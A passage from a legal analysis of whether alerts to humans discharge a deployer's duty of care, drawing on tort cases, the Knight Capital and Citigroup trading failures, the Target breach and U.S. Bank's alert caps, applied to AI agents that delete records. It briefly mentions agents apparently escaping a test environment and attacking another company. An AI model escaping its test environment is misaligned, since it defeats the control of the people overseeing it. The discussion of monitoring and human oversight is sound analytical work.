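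A second product case more closely resembles a monitor failure. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a milling machine that backed into a worker and crushed his foot and leg after its reversing alarm failed to sound. The manufacturer had warned workers to stay ten feet away, look out for other people, and check that the alarm was working. Despite these warnings, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld an award of $16.7 million, holding that warnings do not "immunize" the maker of a defectively designed product. By the same reasoning, telling staff to check a monitor every morning would not by itself protect a deployer that could reasonably have made the monitor more reliable.

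### Warnings in ordinary negligence

The same result can be reached outside product law. Section 18(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on physical harm, which also contains the duty rules in sections 7 and 37, applies to anyone whose conduct creates a risk. A defendant who gives an adequate warning can still fall short of reasonable care by not taking further precautions if some risk foreseeably remains.

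The rule fits a deployer better than comment l does because it doesn't require a product or a seller. But it allows a finding of negligence without requiring one. Some risk remains after almost any warning, and nobody has to remove all of it. A jury would weigh the remaining risk against the burden of the extra precaution. In the clinic example, the risk was that an engineer would misread a message about the deletion of medical records, and the extra precaution was a pause.

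Section 18 is mainly about warnings to people who will encounter the danger. The alert to the records company's own engineer was hardly such a warning, because it gave the patient no chance to avoid the harm. The company could rely on the section more easily if it had alerted the clinic.

English law has a similar rule for people who control premises. Under section 2(4)(a) of the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, a warning alone absolves an occupier only if, in all the circumstances, it was enough to enable the visitor to be reasonably safe. In *Roles v Nathan* (1963), two chimney sweeps died from carbon monoxide while working on a boiler's flue, after repeated warnings about the fumes. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that the warnings were enough, since the sweeps knew the danger and could have kept away from it.

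Lord Denning contrasted that case with a house that visitors can reach only by a rotten footbridge. A warning sign on the bridge does not make them safe, because they have to cross anyway. If there is a sound bridge upstream and the sign directs visitors to it, the warning is enough. A clinic that learns of the deletions and can switch to a backup copy of its records is like the visitors who can use the sound bridge. If the clinic can neither pause the agent nor see patients without the database, it cannot avoid the danger even after an alert.

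American landowners can also be liable to people who knew of the danger. Section 343A(1) of the Restatement (Second), quoted in a 2010 Texas Supreme Court dissent, protects a landowner from claims over known or obvious dangers, except where the owner "should anticipate the harm" anyway. Chief Justice Clement's opinion in *Kandil-Elsayed v. F & E Oil* went further in Michigan, where the obviousness of a danger no longer affects whether the owner owes a duty, only whether the owner breached it and how far the injured person shares the blame. Under a similar rule, a records company that alerted a clinic would still owe a duty, but it could use the alert to argue that it did not breach the duty or that the clinic shares the fault.

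That argument can succeed. The security trade magazine SDM describes an Ohio case in which a husband sued an alarm company after a house fire. His wife had repeatedly ignored notices of a low battery in a smoke detector. On those facts, her negligence outweighed any by the company. She was herself at risk and able to deal with the problem, whereas the clinic's patient was not in that position.

### When the person warned does not act

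A deployer usually alerts a colleague or employee who has some power over the danger, much as a hospital nurse who sees a patient getting worse tells the doctor. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, Schaefer (1965), writing for the Illinois Supreme Court, considered what happens if the doctor does not correct the problem.

Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game. John Alexander, the doctor on emergency call, put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes became swollen and dark, then cold and numb. Over the next three days Alexander notched the cast, cut it back a few inches, and finally split it with a saw, cutting the leg on both sides. One witness said the stench in the room was the worst since the Second World War. Darling moved to a hospital in St Louis after another eleven days. The head of orthopaedic surgery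 there concluded that swelling or bleeding inside the tight cast had interfered with the circulation, and surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee. Alexander settled for $40,000. The jury found the hospital liable for $150,000, and the court subtracted the settlement.

The hospital argued that only licensed individuals can practise medicine, so it was "powerless under the law to forbid or command" anything a doctor did. On this view, it owed Darling care in choosing its doctors, and the treatment was up to them. Schaefer rejected this view as out of date because hospitals employ staff, charge for treatment, and present themselves as places that will try to cure people.

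The court upheld the verdict on either of two grounds. The jury could find that the nurses had not checked the circulation often enough, and that skilled nurses would have recognised a danger that would become irreversible within hours. At that point the nurses had a duty to tell the doctor and, if he failed to act, the hospital authorities. The jury could also find the hospital negligent for never reviewing Alexander's work or requiring him to consult a specialist.

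So the result did not rest only on the duty to go over the doctor's head. The nurses would also have achieved little by repeating themselves to Alexander, who had seen the leg and cut the cast himself. The hospital authorities could have brought in someone else.

West Virginia's highest court took a similar view in *Utter v. United Hospital Center* (1977), where a patient lost part of an arm after nurses watched it deteriorate in a cast. The hospital's manual directed nurses to take such a problem to the head of the department if the attending doctor did not deal with it. The nurses had not done this, and the court upheld the verdict against the hospital.

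Hospitals have also won, as in *Gafner v. Down East Community Hospital* (1999). The parents of a child injured at birth argued that the hospital should have had a policy requiring doctors to consult a specialist in high-risk deliveries. Maine's highest court refused to recognise such a duty, partly because it was reluctant to make hospitals control independent doctors. A deployer could not easily use that argument about its own on-call engineer, whom it employs and can instruct.

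### Escalation inside a deployer

The records company's position is in some ways easier than the Illinois hospital's. A nurse who goes over a doctor's head challenges someone with more training, and may suffer for it at work. A monitor can automatically page a second engineer if the first does not respond within ten minutes, and then a manager with authority to pause the agent. Setting this up costs so little that a company would struggle to explain why it hadn't.

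Escalation is less clearly required when the first person responds but makes a bad decision. A claimant might compare the OpenAI staff who let the run continue on 27 June to Alexander, who was also dealing with the problem and got it wrong, and argue that someone more senior should have reviewed their advice. But the nurses' duty in the Illinois case arose from a danger skilled nurses would have recognised. OpenAI could reply that its staff had no comparable sign of an attack on another company. That reply is weaker if the relevant danger was agents escaping their test environment, because some staff had seen signs of that in May.

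The hospital in Schaefer also argued that it had done what other hospitals in the area did, and deployers are likely to make a similar argument. The court accepted custom as evidence of what is feasible, but not as the final test. It quoted Judge Learned Hand's statement in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. Even if every deployer of coding agents only sent alerts, a court could find that all of them should have done more.

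The hospital's bylaws, the state licensing regulations and the accreditation standards helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital should have known, but did not set the standard of care. A deployer's written escalation policy could therefore help a claimant who shows that staff ignored it. Following the policy would help the deployer, but a jury could still find the policy inadequate.

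The main limit on the comparison is time. The nurses in Darling had hours, perhaps days, to find someone else, and the records company had two hours. Each extra person in a chain of command adds delay, so after an incident as fast as the one at PocketOS, the claimant would have to argue for a safer design, as Martinez did.

### An alarm company that received the alarm

Part of the complaint in the hospital case was that nobody had looked closely enough. *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (Kaye, 1992), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, concerned a company that received a clear signal and did nothing.

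Holmes Protection monitored the fire alarm of a 42-storey building in Manhattan and had agreed to notify the fire department immediately of any alarm. On Saturday 13 April 1985, the owner asked Holmes to take the system out of service while people worked in the building. Holmes would still receive alarms but would not pass them on. Holmes restored normal service that evening.

The building's chief engineer did not know this and called on Monday morning to have the service restored. The call came at 7.58, according to the New York Appellate Division's *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp*, the lower appeal court's decision in the same case. The dispatcher, allegedly an untrained substitute, became confused and assumed without asking that the engineer wanted the system taken out of service. Fire signals started to arrive about eight minutes later, and the dispatcher ignored them. The Appellate Division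 records that the engineer himself eventually reported the fire, which had spread on the 28th floor. The owner claimed more than $7 million.

The trial judge saw only a "misadventure" arising from miscommunication and dismissed the claims against Holmes. The Court of Appeals disagreed, holding that a jury should decide whether the dispatcher's conduct was a simple mistake or reckless indifference, which would be gross negligence.

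Holmes had argued that its obligations came only from its contract, so the owner could sue only for breach of contract. The court held that Holmes also owed a duty of care under tort law. *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (Konon, 1994) explains that this duty came partly from the nature of the work, since careless fire monitoring can have "catastrophic consequences" and the public has an interest in the work being done well. Twenty years later, the same court found no such separate duty in a case about a bank's burglar alarm. A company that monitors AI agents for other businesses might therefore owe a tort duty if the agents handle drug doses, but only contractual duties if they handle invoices.

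Holmes did not start the fire and could not put it out. It could only telephone the fire department, or call the engineer back to check what he had meant. It had to act because it had received the signal. The records company had more control over its hazard, because it ran the agent and could pause it. If receiving an alert obliged Holmes to act, it would be odd for an alert to relieve the records company, which could stop the danger itself, of the duty to act.

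The records company could point out that Holmes's entire service was passing on alarms, as it had promised to do. That difference is real but not decisive, because the records company's own duty comes from the risk it created by running the agent, and it chose to have an engineer receive the alerts.

People testing AI systems are also likely to make the dispatcher's mistake. He thought he had been told to expect signals that meant nothing, much as OpenAI's staff may have expected alerts from a hacking test. A jury could find the mistake understandable, but it could also ask why nobody made a quick check.

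### What a contractual waiver covers

Holmes's contract excluded liability for its negligence. If that exclusion failed, another clause limited damages to $250 or a tenth of the annual charge, whichever was less. New York courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, and Kaye accepted that they would protect Holmes from a claim of ordinary negligence. But public policy prevents them from covering gross negligence, which in this setting means conduct that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing or shows reckless indifference to other people's rights. Whether the clauses protected Holmes therefore depended largely on how a jury would judge the dispatcher's conduct.

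In *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (Ciparick, 2012), burglars spent several hours of a March weekend cutting into a Manhattan bank vault with gas torches. They took about $590,000 in cash and property worth some $927,000 from customers' safe deposit boxes. Nobody called the police until an employee opened the branch on Monday. The bank alleged that its two alarm companies, ADT and Diebold, had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning. An expert counted 17 telephone line failures in the previous three months. According to the bank, the companies neither investigated nor told anyone at the branch.

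The court held that these allegations, if true, amounted to gross negligence. Ciparick contrasted them with an earlier claim by a fur dealer, who complained that an alarm company had installed too few detectors and never inspected the premises after the dealer moved in. The dealer's allegations amounted to ordinary negligence at most. The bank's case differed because its alarm companies allegedly knew about the malfunctions and did nothing.

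In other cases, courts have set a high bar for gross negligence. A New York appeal court held that an employee who twice failed to respond to a possible burglary signal, despite hourly reminders, had shown only ordinary negligence. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes a customer, Ms Lansky, who lost her claim against the alarm company Protection One, whose operator had only left her a voicemail. The article accepts that the operator may have been negligent, and perhaps should have tried to send the police, but stresses that this is far from gross negligence.

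Other claims have survived. In *Lenoci v Secure Alarm Installations, LLC*, a New York court let a claim proceed for gross negligence in installing and monitoring an alarm. Security Sales & Integration's *Court to Determine if Alarm Company Was Willfully and Wantonly Negligent* describes a house with a low-temperature alarm where a frozen pipe caused $250,000 of damage. The monitoring company had apparently called a disconnected number or nobody at all. A federal appeals court sitting in Minnesota revived the claim because the trial court had confused "willful and wanton negligence" with gross negligence. The outcome can evidently depend on how the exception is worded and which state's law applies.

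Alerting the customer has some value for a deployer whose contracts include a waiver. Part of the bank's complaint was that the alarm companies had told nobody at the branch. If the records company warned the clinics promptly, the clinics would find it harder to portray a slow response as reckless indifference, and the waiver might hold. Alerts that stay inside the company could have the opposite effect, because a month of unanswered messages to its own engineers would suggest that it knew about the problem, much as ADT and Diebold allegedly knew about the malfunctions.

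A differently worded contract may protect even a grossly negligent company. The bank's contract with Diebold required the bank to insure itself against theft and to seek compensation for any loss only from its insurer. The court enforced that clause and dismissed the claim against Diebold, because the clause set out who would insure the loss rather than simply excusing Diebold from liability. The bank's contract with ADT had no such clause, so the bank could pursue its contract claim against ADT for its own losses.

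These clauses mainly affect the businesses that agree to them. In the Manhattan fire case, the makers and installers of the alarm equipment were also defendants, and they wanted Holmes to share any damages they had to pay the owner. As Konon explains, they needed to prove only ordinary negligence by Holmes. The owner had accepted the waiver, so it would need to prove gross negligence to make Holmes share what the owner owed its tenants. In the clinic example, the patient has no agreement with the records company. A waiver in the company's contract with the clinics might defeat the clinics' claim for lost files, but it would not ordinarily defeat the patient's claim for the hospital stay.

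## Knight Capital and Citigroup: warnings that did not stop the trading

In the tyre, hospital and fire-alarm cases, judges and juries decided after the event what a careful defendant would have done. Written rules settle much of this in advance for firms that trade shares by computer. Regulators have enforced those rules against two firms whose systems produced many warnings. Staff at Knight Capital did not act on the warnings in 2012, and a trader at Citigroup dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click in 2022.

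At both Knight and Citigroup, software kept trading in a way nobody at the firm intended, while people who could have stopped it had information that something was wrong. Neither incident involved an AI agent. Knight's trouble came from old code and Citigroup's from a typing mistake.

### How Knight's router lost count

Knight was a New Jersey stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described what went wrong at Knight in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

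One of Knight's main systems was a router called SMARS. It received a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent order was filled. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part in a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August 2012.

The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that halted the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anyone switched it on.

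Knight's programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Setting it to "yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code. That was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

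When the market opened at 9.30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

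### Ninety-seven emails and one screen

The first warnings came at about 8.01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Some pre-market orders for the new programme caused an internal system to send automatic emails to a group of Knight's staff. By 9.30 it had sent 97 emails, which referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong.

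Knight had not designed the 97 emails as system alerts, and staff did not generally review them when they arrived. The SEC called them a "potential opportunity" to find and fix the fault in time, and said that a procedure for feeding such messages into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the day's events. It criticized Knight for having no such procedure. It did not find that anyone had understood the emails and done nothing, or that failing to act on them was a violation in itself.

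A court applying agency law would probably not treat Knight as knowing the contents of unread emails. A claimant would do better to argue that Knight was careless in sending error messages to people who had no instructions to read them.

Knight's senior staff had a clearer warning once trading began. On PMON, the firm's main risk monitor, they saw a large volume of positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but PMON did not display limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and lagged when trading was heavy. Above all, Knight had not connected PMON to order entry, so exceeding a limit did not block new orders.

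Knight had no procedure for a serious incident, so the staff then had to improvise. Its technology team searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

This is a problem for any deployer that relies on people responding to alerts. Knight's staff did respond, and they were presumably competent, but they were trying to diagnose the fault while the firm was losing roughly $10 million a minute. They could have disconnected SMARS without a diagnosis, but someone would have had to know that they were allowed and expected to do it.

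### What Rule 15c3-5 required

The SEC based its case mainly on Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010 for brokers with access to the exchanges. Subsection (b) requires a broker to have risk controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. Under subsection (c), the controls must be reasonably designed to prevent the entry of orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, and of erroneous orders, such as duplicates. Subsection (e) requires regular reviews and an annual certificate from the chief executive.

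Subsection (c) uses the word "prevent", so alerting someone to a bad order after the system has sent it cannot meet the requirement, however quickly the alert arrives.

Two of the findings therefore concerned missing automatic stops. Knight had no adequate control at the point where orders left SMARS for the market, such as comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. It also had no firm-wide financial limit that would automatically block further orders. Even close monitoring of PMON would not have brought Knight into compliance, because PMON displayed positions only after the trades had happened and, in the regulator's words, "relied entirely on human monitoring".

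Knight's lack of an incident procedure violated the broader requirement in subsection (b). The SEC found that Knight needed to give its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Rule 15c3-5, as the order describes it, does not expressly require this, so the SEC was reading a specific duty into general words. A court might similarly read a specific duty into the general standard of reasonable care.

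Knight would have struggled to argue that automatic stops were impractical, because one of its trading groups already automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. The firm had also had an earlier warning about its controls in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

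The violation also depended little on the emails. According to the SEC, Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before the first email, so Knight would have been in violation even if 1 August 2012 had passed without incident. If an employee had read the emails and repaired the eighth server by nine o'clock, Knight would have avoided the $460 million loss but would still have lacked the required controls.

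Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order calls the violations wilful, but in securities law that means only that Knight knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Because the case settled, no court tested the SEC's reading of subsection (b), so the order is better evidence of what the SEC expects than of what a judge would have held.

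### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading company had more automatic controls than Knight. These included hard blocks, which an individual trader could not override, and soft blocks, which produced a warning but let the trader carry on. Two British regulators investigated how an enormous order got past both: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

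According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, to offset the risk of a client's deal. The order system had separate fields for dollar value and units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

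The trader checked the size of the basket, but the field the trader looked at showed the expected number, minus 58 million, by coincidence. That field normally showed the basket's value, using a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of minus one instead. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 8.56 the system displayed a pop-up listing 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The list mixed hard and soft blocks, and the pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all". The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list. A soft block on the basket's total value was triggered, but because of the missing price data its message stated only that the system could not find the value. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that this message was at the bottom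 of the list.

The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. The FCA refers to two hard blocks because it counts the limits, one of $2 billion and one of 200 million shares, both of which applied to each order separately. The Prudential Regulation Authority's figure of 65 is the number of warnings in the pop-up that reported a breach of either limit. Presumably seven of the 58 orders exceeded both limits and so produced two warnings each.

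A final confirmation box then showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". That total was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

Citigroup's trading system turned away seven more orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. It passed the other 284 to an algorithm that planned to sell the shares in small slices over the rest of the day. Four automatic controls then suspended most of these orders as they began to trade. The FCA's figures account for the whole basket:

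| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | $163 billion |
| They were still open when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

Software thus stopped or suspended about 94 per cent of the basket by value. The slicing also kept most of the remaining orders from reaching the market at once. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over four per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

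One more hard block, a limit on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the incident. The London desk had none until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the incident.

### The alerts that nobody escalated

As the 284 orders entered the algorithm, the system generated 284 alerts in six seconds, one for every order above $25 million. The alerts did not block or suspend anything. The team that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed over at 8.48 to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders.

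When prices fell, that desk answered clients' questions, called Citigroup's trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff could have seen in the desk's own monitoring system that all the alerts came from one desk and one trader. The people covering did not escalate the alerts, and they learned that Citigroup was involved only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

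A second team monitored trading through a separate system, which had filtered out 226 of the 234 main alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9.31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader had dealt with the problem well before then. At 9.07 the trader had opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked another part of the deal correctly. It showed that the firm had sold far more than it should have, and that the amount was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9.10. The incident ended after about 15 minutes because the trader happened to open the risk system for a different reason.

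In an earlier incident, Citigroup's monitors produced no alert. In May 2021 a software bug disabled a control against duplicate orders, and one of the firm's routers sent an exchange more than a million orders at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed, but Citigroup's monitoring staff did not, because the disabled control was also supposed to notify them. If a deployer uses the same software to limit an AI agent and to report on it, one bug could disable both protections.

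### Why Citigroup could not blame the trader

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to the FCA (2024).

The Prudential Regulation Authority accepted that the trader's mistake was the immediate cause. The warnings had also reached the person best placed to act on them. The trader had created the order, received the pop-up before any shares were sold, and could have cancelled everything with one click. If alerting a human were enough, Citigroup should have had a good defence. But both regulators criticised the firm for designing a pop-up that a trader could dismiss without reading, and for having no hard block behind it.

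Citigroup had reason to know that its soft blocks were weak. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. That November, another trader on the same kind of desk closed a pop-up that contained a genuine warning, and explained that traders often saw the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. Frequent warnings can lead to alert fatigue, which researchers have measured in experiments covered later. The Prudential Regulation Authority had already criticised the firm's trading controls several times, and considered the failings "all the more egregious" as a result.

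Citigroup's alerts mattered more in one respect than Knight's emails, which were error messages that nobody had a duty to read. Citigroup had designed its alerts as a safeguard and assigned a team to monitor them. The FCA's Principle 2 requires a firm to act with "due skill, care and diligence", and the FCA found that Citigroup breached it partly by failing to escalate and respond to the 284 alerts. When a firm relies on alerts in this way, a poor response can itself be a breach, in addition to any failure to install automatic stops.

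Principle 2 sounds much like the duty of care in negligence, and the FCA classed the breaches as negligent or inadvertent when it set the fine. But the FCA was applying its own rule in a settled case, so a court deciding a negligence claim would not have to follow its reasoning, though it could find it persuasive.

### What the European rules require after an alert

Part of the law behind the Citigroup case comes from European standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm, which require firms to act on alerts as well as generate them. Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to monitor its algorithmic trading in real time, with systems that generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The same paragraph requires a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert, including an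 orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary.

Article 12 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm can leave the decision to cancel to people, because article 12 does not require software to make it. Cancelling open orders would not have reversed Citigroup's $1.4 billion of sales, and it would have achieved little at Knight while SMARS was still sending new ones. Article 14 therefore requires separate arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system without disrupting the market.

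Article 15 requires automatic stops. Firms must block orders that are unusually large or priced outside set limits, and must limit the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also use a throttle, a control close to what Knight needed, which counts how often an algorithm has repeated a strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the throttle disables the system until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

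Firms can still send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. At Citigroup, by contrast, the person who made the mistake could override the soft blocks on their own.

These requirements remain in force in both the EU and the UK, which kept the regulation when it left the EU. An October 2025 update to the version in the FCA's Handbook, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), changed article 9, on annual self-assessment, but not articles 12 and 16. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that the FCA's own conduct rules add to these requirements.

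The current EU guidance is the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It draws on a review that followed a 2022 "flash crash" in Nordic markets, apparently the one that coincided with Citigroup's error. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, whatever the firm calls it.

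ESMA also recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order details. That might have helped at Citigroup, although a trader in a hurry could repeat the same mistake. Repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff as well as the trader. The briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026), but the articles it interprets are.

An AI agent that trades shares would fall under the same rules. ESMA acknowledges that the regulation does not mention AI, but counts as an algorithm any set of computerised instructions that autonomously determines at least one feature of an order, such as its price or timing. The rules still apply if a trader approves each order, and the investment firm remains fully responsible for complying if it bought the algorithm from somebody else. The law therefore already settles much of the question about alerts for these firms. They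 must send alerts, respond to them, be able to cancel their orders, and have software that blocks the worst errors without waiting for a person to act.

### How a specific rule differs from a duty of care

The company in the clinic example does not trade shares, so none of these rules binds it. If it deletes patients' records and an injured patient sues, the court will ask what reasonable care required, which could differ from what these rules require.

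Regulators require trading firms to have automatic blocks, so a firm cannot defend itself by arguing that the burden of the blocks outweighs their benefit, an argument the records company can still make to a jury.

Regulators can also act without an injured claimant. Knight itself suffered the largest loss on 1 August, and it could not sue over its own error. Investors who traded at distorted prices would have struggled to bring a negligence claim, because any losses were purely financial and some investors had gained. When harm is spread thinly across a market, a specific rule may be the only law under which the firm can be held liable. The patient who received the wrong drug has a much more conventional claim.

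Even detailed rules leave much to judgement, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Firms set their own hard blocks, and Citigroup set a limit of $2 billion for a single order, which the FCA considered far too high to be effective. Rule 15c3-5 requires controls to be "reasonably designed". Article 16 requires staff to take remedial action "where necessary", so a team that investigates an alert and sensibly decides to let the system run may have complied. OpenAI's decision to let its test continue on 27 June would not automatically have broken a rule worded like that. It would have depended on whether stopping was necessary, given what the staff knew.

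A claimant could still use the trading rules as evidence of what is feasible, as the licensing regulations were used in the Illinois hospital case. The patient could argue that an entire industry runs much faster systems with automatic limits and a way to shut them down, so a company handling medical records could have the same controls.

The company's best answer is that a trading error is easier to define. Software can recognise a $444 billion order as a mistake without knowing why it was placed, whereas it may take a person to tell whether two patient files are duplicates. That is a fair reason not to require an automatic stop for every doubtful deletion, but a weaker one for having no limit on the number of deletions, because enforcing a limit only requires counting them.

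## Target and U.S. Bank: alerts without the means to act on them

Trading firms must have software that blocks the worst errors, but data security and banking depend more on people reading alerts and acting on them. Staff at the American retailer Target received alerts about an intrusion in 2013 and did nothing. U.S. Bank limited how many alerts its software could produce because it employed so few investigators. An employee may be at fault for ignoring an alert, but only managers decide how many people to hire to answer alerts.

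### What Target's software detected

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) describes the sequence of events. The committee's staff compiled it from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details may be wrong.

Attackers stole network credentials from a refrigeration contractor and first entered Target's network on 12 November 2013. By 30 November they had infected most of its checkout terminals with software that copied card details as customers paid. That day they installed a second program on one of Target's servers to move the stolen data out of the network.

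Target used detection software from the security company FireEye. The software sent an urgent alert each time the attackers installed a version of the second program, on 30 November and again around midnight on 2 December. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November.

Target had a team in India watching its systems around the clock, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), which summarises a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation. The alarm also reached a security team in Minneapolis, which did not react. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach only on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted the company. The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

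The Senate staff could only guess why nobody acted on the FireEye alert. It had the generic name "malware.binary", and if the system raised alarms often, the team may have taken this one for a false positive.

FireEye's software could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had not enabled this feature. The Senate staff concluded that Target could have blocked the second program either by allowing automatic deletion or by following up the alerts. A retailer may have sensible reasons not to let software delete files from its servers in the busiest weeks of the year, but without automatic deletion, Target needed its staff to respond to the alerts.

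Target probably had time to prevent most of the harm. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Businessweek's finding that the alerts came before any card data left the network. That seems right for 30 November but doubtful for the later alerts, because one security company dated the first transfers to 2 December. The transfers continued for two weeks, so even a late response could have saved some of the data.

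### Why the banks' negligence claim survived

Banks that had issued the stolen cards sued Target, which asked the court to dismiss the case. In his *Memorandum and Order* (2014), Judge Paul Magnuson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the negligence claim proceed.

Target argued that the hackers caused the harm. Under Minnesota law, a company generally has no duty to protect others from a third party's crime unless it has a special relationship with them, and courts recognise few such relationships. But Magnuson held that the banks had plausibly alleged that Target's own conduct created a foreseeable risk. He found that the allegation that Target purposely disabled a security feature was enough by itself to plead direct negligence. He did not name the feature, but it was probably FireEye's automatic deletion.

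The alleged failure to heed "the warning signs as the hackers' attack began" also counted against Target. Magnuson considered it when deciding whether Target owed the banks a duty at all, because Minnesota courts treat foreseeability as part of that question. He also relied on a Minnesota statute that limits how long businesses may keep card data, which suggested that the legislature wanted companies to protect that data.

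A deployer would find Target's main argument harder to make, because the harm would come from an agent it chose to run rather than from criminals who had broken in.

However, a motion to dismiss tests only whether the complaint describes a plausible claim. Magnuson had to assume the banks' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Target disabled anything or that its staff were careless. Target also did not contest causation or damages at that stage. Magnuson dealt with breach in one sentence, so the ruling gives no guidance on how quickly a reasonable security team would have responded.

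The banks, filing as the Financial Institution Plaintiffs (2015), then asked the court to let them sue as a class. The claims later settled, and no jury decided whether ignoring the alerts was negligent.

### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to monitor transactions for signs of crime. A bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of $5,000 or more is suspicious. As with imputed knowledge in agency law, failing to draw the obvious conclusion does not excuse a bank from this duty.

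The best evidence of what U.S. Bank did is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed was true. From 2004 the bank used a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace. One part scored each transaction monthly on how unusual it was for that customer. Another ran rules, called "queries", that searched for particular signs of suspicious activity. Investigators examined alerts and decided whether the bank should file a report.

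A bank that bases its monitoring on risk investigates everything that scores at or above a chosen level of risk, so the number of alerts rises and falls with the amount of suspicious activity. U.S. Bank instead fixed the number of alerts from its scoring tool, on the software vendor's recommendation, and cut it from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped the six of its 22 queries that produced the most alerts.

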